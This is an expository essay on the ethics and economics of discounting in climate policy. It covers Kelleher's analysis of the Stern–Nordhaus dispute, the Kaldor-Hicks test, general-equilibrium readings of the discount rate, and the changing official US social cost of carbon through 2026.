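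Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, describes cost-benefit analysis as weighing the goodness of benefits against the badness of costs, which fits Kelleher's suggestion. But some economists want it to do more. Mogensen points out that Dasgupta lets present people's responsibility for inequality between generations influence the choice of η. Kelleher therefore has to show that economists should leave such judgments out.

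If he is right, ρ should be zero apart from any allowance for extinction, but that alone would not oblige present people to save two-thirds of their income. An economist could report that preventing the eruption makes the world better if humanity lasts another 467 years after it, but whether present people may refuse to pay for prevention would remain a separate moral question.

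## Setting the discount rate by market interest rates

Many economists set δ equal to the return that investors earn in financial markets and then look for values of ρ and η that fit it, because they would rather not argue about those values on moral grounds. Suppose investors earn 6 percent a year and consumption grows by 2 percent. The Ramsey formula then requires 2η + ρ to equal 6 percent, so an economist who takes η to be 2 infers a ρ of 2 percent, while one who takes η to be 1 infers a ρ of 4 percent. Their discount rates differ only if growth changes. If it slowed to 1 percent, the first would discount at 4 percent and the second at 5.

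Economists call this approach descriptivism and the choice of ρ and η by ethical argument prescriptivism. Both terms come from a 1995 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Kelleher finds the terms imperfect because descriptivists recommend policies too. Nordhaus, the best-known descriptivist, wrote in 2007 that the rates philosophers or the British government find acceptable are "irrelevant to determining the appropriate discount rate".

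In his 2017 article on the dispute, Kelleher distinguishes three reasons for using market rates and two versions of prescriptivism. He rejects two of the reasons, opportunity cost and compensation, but he thinks the third reason and both versions of prescriptivism are compatible with one another.

### Opportunity cost

Suppose a government can spend $100 today on a climate project that will produce $1,000 of benefits in 100 years. If financial investments earn 6 percent a year, the same $100 would grow to about $33,930 in that time, and investing about $2.95 would be enough to produce the $1,000. (Kelleher gives roughly $40,000 and $2.50, which fit continuous compounding.) The project therefore returns less than investing the money would. Discounting the $1,000 at 6 percent leads to the same conclusion, since its present value of $2.95 is far below the project's $100 cost.

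Broome objects that the return to investors leaves out the harm their investments do to everyone else. In a variant of an example Kelleher uses, a $100 investment in a paper mill returns $107 next year and the same investment in a cleaner business returns $103, but the mill's pollution then does 25 cents of damage a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, that damage is valued at $3.45 as of next year, so the mill is still the better investment. At Stern's 1.4 percent, it is valued at $8.95, and the cleaner business is better. An analyst therefore needs a discount rate before correcting the mill's return for pollution, and cannot get that rate from the return itself.

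Kelleher calls this a decisive reason not to use private returns as the social discount rate. This doesn't mean the $100 project is a good one, because an investment that grows to $33,930 could do a lot of damage and still be better. The economists Goulder and Williams explain when the comparison matters in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* (2012). At Stern's rate the project's benefits have a present value of $249, so it is worth doing if the only alternative is to do nothing. If the government could invest the $100 and give the proceeds to people a century from now, that would be better still, but a high market return is no evidence that the government will leave the money invested and pass it on.

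### Compensation

Kelleher also rejects a second argument, which he names after Goulder and Williams. It relies on the idea of a potential Pareto improvement, a change whose winners could fully compensate its losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually compensate them. Economists call the test for such a change the Kaldor-Hicks test.

Suppose people today would accept $5 to cut their emissions by some amount, and people in 100 years would pay $1,000 for the resulting improvement in the climate. Today's generation could borrow $5 to compensate itself and leave the debt to people in the future. At 6 percent interest, the debt would grow to about $1,697, more than the improvement is worth to them. At 3 percent, it would grow to only $96, and both generations could gain. Discounting the $1,000 at the market rate is a quicker way to get the same answers, since its present value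 is $2.95 at 6 percent, which is less than the $5 borrowed, and $52 at 3 percent, which is more. The market rate is the right one here because it determines how fast the debt grows.

Kelleher finds evidence that Nordhaus reasons this way. In his 2007 review of Stern's report, Nordhaus imagined a generation that cuts emissions and borrows enough to make up for its losses. People living more than 50 years later inherit the debt but are still better off. The federal working group that produced the US social cost of carbon in 2010 explicitly cited the Kaldor-Hicks test.

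Kelleher thinks the test is a bad guide to policy even when analysts use the right interest rate for it. A policy can pass without anyone compensating the losers, who are then left worse off. If a policy gives $11 to a person living on $100,000 and takes $10 from a person living on $1,000, it passes, although at η = 1 the loss matters about 91 times as much as the gain. Economists who rely on the test usually decline to compare different people's well-being, so they cannot count this difference against the policy.

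The test also has technical faults. Analysts usually check whether the winners would pay more in total than the losers would accept as compensation, but Kelleher cites a 1974 proof by the economist Robin Boadway that a policy can pass this check even when the winners could not compensate the losers. Sometimes a change and its reversal both pass the test, so an analyst following it would have to recommend each in turn.

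Goulder and Williams defend the test more modestly. They say that, other things being equal, most people find a policy more appealing if it passes, and they concede that the test ignores who gains and who loses. Their defense is reasonable where a government could arrange the compensation, for example through public debt, but it does not answer the technical objections.

Goulder and Williams mainly propose using two discount rates, a market rate for testing whether compensation is possible and a rate from the Ramsey formula for judging whether a policy raises social welfare. They think the dispute has lasted partly because Nordhaus's DICE model uses the same function to predict how much people will save and to evaluate the outcome. An economist who adjusts ρ and η until the predicted savings look realistic therefore also sets the ethical weights. Goulder and Williams would keep that function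 for predictions and add a separate value function for judging outcomes.

The choice of discount rate could make a large difference to climate policy. They put Nordhaus's rate at 4.3 percent, based on a ρ of 3 percent, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent. At that rate, the best policy in DICE cut emissions by 14 percent in 2015, with a carbon price of $35 a ton. At Stern's rate of 1.4 percent, it cut them by 53 percent, with a price of $360.

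### Three questions, three rates

Kelleher thinks the remaining positions can all be right because their supporters are answering different questions. Some prescriptivists want to know which path of consumption is best when every moral consideration counts, including rights and duties. Others want only to rank the paths by how good they make the world. A descriptivist may want to know which path the present generation prefers, and interest rates are evidence about that. A saver who won't postpone spending for less than 3 percent interest shows how much she prefers to consume now, and so does a shopper who pays 20 percent on a credit card. The same analyst could use a different discount rate for each of the three questions without contradicting herself.

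Kelleher reads Weitzman as a descriptivist of this sort. Weitzman called Stern's near-zero ρ paternalistic and compared Stern to an economist who confuses his own taste for apples over oranges with other people's.

In *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*, Kelleher makes two objections to relying on such preferences. The first is that what people do with their money does not settle what they ought to do for future generations. The second, which Stern had also made, is that savers and borrowers mostly act in their own interest, whereas climate policy requires people to decide together what they owe to others. Some economists instead infer ρ and η from the investments of elected governments, which partly avoids the second objection but not the first. Kelleher suggests that researchers could ask people directly, for example in focus groups, but he knows of no such work on a large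 enough scale.

The three positions become incompatible when a government has to set one carbon price. Kelleher argues that only a ranking that includes every relevant moral consideration can show which policy is optimal. A descriptivist may therefore report which policy best fits the present generation's preferences, but may not call it optimal without further argument. The same limit applies to Stern, who concluded that strong action was warranted even though his value function left out rights and justice.

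### Nordhaus and general equilibrium

By 2024 Kelleher had a different account of Nordhaus's approach. *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* suggests that Nordhaus might be working in general equilibrium theory, which studies how prices and trade shape a whole economy. The theory's only ethical standard is Pareto efficiency, which an outcome meets if no feasible change would give one person an outcome they prefer without giving someone else an outcome they like less.

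Pollution makes an economy inefficient when the people it harms have no way to pay the polluters to stop. People in 2125 might gladly give up some wealth for a cooler climate, but they cannot bargain with people alive now. Kelleher imagines a trustee who bargains for them and pays present people to emit less, using a loan that future people repay. After the bargaining, a driver who burns a gallon of gasoline pays its market price and also gives up what the trustee would have paid her not to burn it. A carbon tax equal to that lost payment could take the place of the missing market. To calculate the tax, an economist uses market interest rates to discount what future people would pay, because those are the rates at which a present person can exchange money now for money later.

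The economist may also use a function with the same form as the value function behind the Ramsey formula. If people care about their descendants, but less with each generation by a constant percentage, and certain other assumptions hold, every efficient outcome maximizes a function of that form. Different values of ρ and η pick out different efficient outcomes, some of which leave future people much richer than others do. Used this way, the function identifies an outcome but doesn't measure how good it is.

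Heutel and Kelleher (2024), in *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*, point out that these functions do not even require comparisons between people. An economist can change the scale on which she measures one person's preferences and still represent every efficient outcome. A utilitarian could not, because changing the scale would change how much that person's gains count against everyone else's.

On this reading, Nordhaus starts from the actual economy, where nobody pays for emissions, and assumes that it maximizes one of these functions under the constraint that emissions aren't cut. He chooses either ρ or η on other grounds and infers the other from observed interest and growth rates. He then removes the constraint, finds the efficient path and calculates the corresponding carbon tax. A ρ of 3 percent therefore describes how fast people's concern for their descendants fades. If Nordhaus isn't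 ranking outcomes, philosophers who accuse him of treating future well-being as less valuable have misread him. Heutel and Kelleher attribute much of the Stern–Nordhaus dispute to this confusion.

Kelleher offers this as a possible reading of Nordhaus, but it does not fully justify using observed rates, because interest rates in an efficient economy would differ from those in the actual one. Nordhaus can infer the efficient rates from the observed ones only by assuming that both economies maximize the same function.

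Kelleher thinks philosophers should instead have asked why climate policy should aim at this particular efficient outcome. Bargaining would produce this outcome if the present generation had the right to pollute as much as it liked and started with its present wealth. If future people had a right to a stable climate, present people would have to pay for permission to emit, and bargaining would produce a different outcome. Nordhaus says his method does not endorse the existing distribution of income, but he never explains why policy should take that distribution as given.

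Nordhaus also leaves out the payments that would make the bargain good for both sides. In the earlier example, people today agree to cut emissions because they receive $5, which their successors repay. He recommends the cut but not the loan, so people today are $5 worse off. Heutel and Kelleher observe that without the payments, the policy leads at best to some other efficient outcome, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer that one. Someone who thinks polluters should pay may like it better, since future people inherit no debt, but that is an argument about justice, not efficiency.

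### Four social costs of carbon

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon from the same functions. They start with the path that consumption would follow without new climate policy and find how much one more ton of carbon dioxide lowers its score. They then find how much the score falls if people consume one dollar less today:

social cost of carbon = fall in score from one more ton / fall in score from one dollar less

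If the ton lowers the score 190 times as much as the dollar does, the social cost of carbon is $190. A different value function can give a different figure, so Kelleher warns against speaking of "the" social cost of carbon.

Kelleher develops this point in his 2025 book, where he argues that the term covers four concepts, each suited to a different task. He sorts them into two families, one from social choice theory, where economists rank outcomes, and the other from general equilibrium theory. The same formula can arise in both, so two economists could each calculate $190 and mean different things. One would mean that the ton makes the world worse by as much as losing $190 of consumption today, and the other that $190 is the tax needed to reach a particular efficient outcome.

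He had already distinguished four concepts in *Social Costs of Carbon and the Veil of Ignorance*, a talk to climate economists, described in Kelleher (2023). The economists had proposed to value climate damage from behind a veil of ignorance, choosing as if they did not know which person they would turn out to be. Kelleher urged them to use a different foundation.

The book recommends a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if each person, and society as a whole, ranks risky prospects consistently, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is, then society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Kelleher told Zeringue (2025), in *J. Paul Kelleher's "The Social Cost of Carbon"*, that most climate economists do not draw on this theorem, though he considers it the proper foundation for their evaluations. He doesn't think it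 makes the social cost of carbon a complete guide to policy. He argues that none of the four concepts captures every ethical consideration that matters, but that governments should still use at least some of them.

### The official American figure

The American government began to use a standard figure for the damage from an extra ton of carbon emissions after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the value of cutting them is "certainly not zero". In 2010, its working group ran three climate-economy models on five forecasts, 10,000 times for each pairing, which gave 150,000 estimates of the damage. It discounted each estimate at 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. Kelleher reports that the group defended the 5 percent rate partly by pointing to the high interest people pay on credit cards.

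Kelleher gives the official figures through 2017, and Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Is About to Get Much More Expensive* gives the later ones. The figures are in dollars of different years, so only the large changes between them are meaningful.

| Year | Central estimate per ton | Discount rate behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $23.80 | 3% |
| 2015 | $36 | 3% |
| 2017 | $1 | 7% |
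| 2021 | $51 | 3% |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% |

In 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow Circular A-4, a 2003 guide from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that sets discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. His administration also counted only damage inside the United States. At 7 percent, $1,000 of damage a century from now has a present value of $1.15.

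The 7 percent rate represents the average return on private investment, so Kelleher makes the same objection to it as to the argument from opportunity cost. His alternative is to count lost returns as a cost, which Circular A-4 itself describes as the better method.

The Biden administration revived the working group, which issued an interim figure of $51. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then proposed $190, an increase that Mondaq attributes largely to a lower discount rate and better science. EPA published the final version in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). Cropper, a peer reviewer, called the report a "huge advance" in comments that EPA (2023) published with its replies. OMB revised Circular A-4 in the same month as the final report. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the default discount rate rose from 1.7 percent in the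 draft to 2 percent in the final version.

On his first day in office in 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. A later order restored the 2003 circular and its rates of 3 and 7 percent, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains.

That May, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House regulatory office, went further in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*. He told agencies they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where they must, he told them to follow the 2003 circular and count only domestic effects unless the law requires more. OMB still listed Clark's memo among its guidance in July 2026. OMB (2026) published new discount rates in March, but they apply to decisions such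 as whether the government should lease or buy, not to regulation.

Clark says the estimates are too uncertain to use, partly because of the choice of discount rate. More data would not remove that uncertainty. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, describe the social cost of carbon as a matter of ethics as much as of science and economics. But uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the harm out, because omitting it from a dollar cost-benefit analysis in effect values it at zero. The figures Goulder and Williams report for 2015, $35 and $360, are both well above zero.

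The 2008 ruling rejected a value of zero. Kelleher thought the first Trump administration kept a small figure in 2017 because it feared a court would require one. Clark instead tells agencies facing such a ruling to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow an appeals court's decision in other cases.
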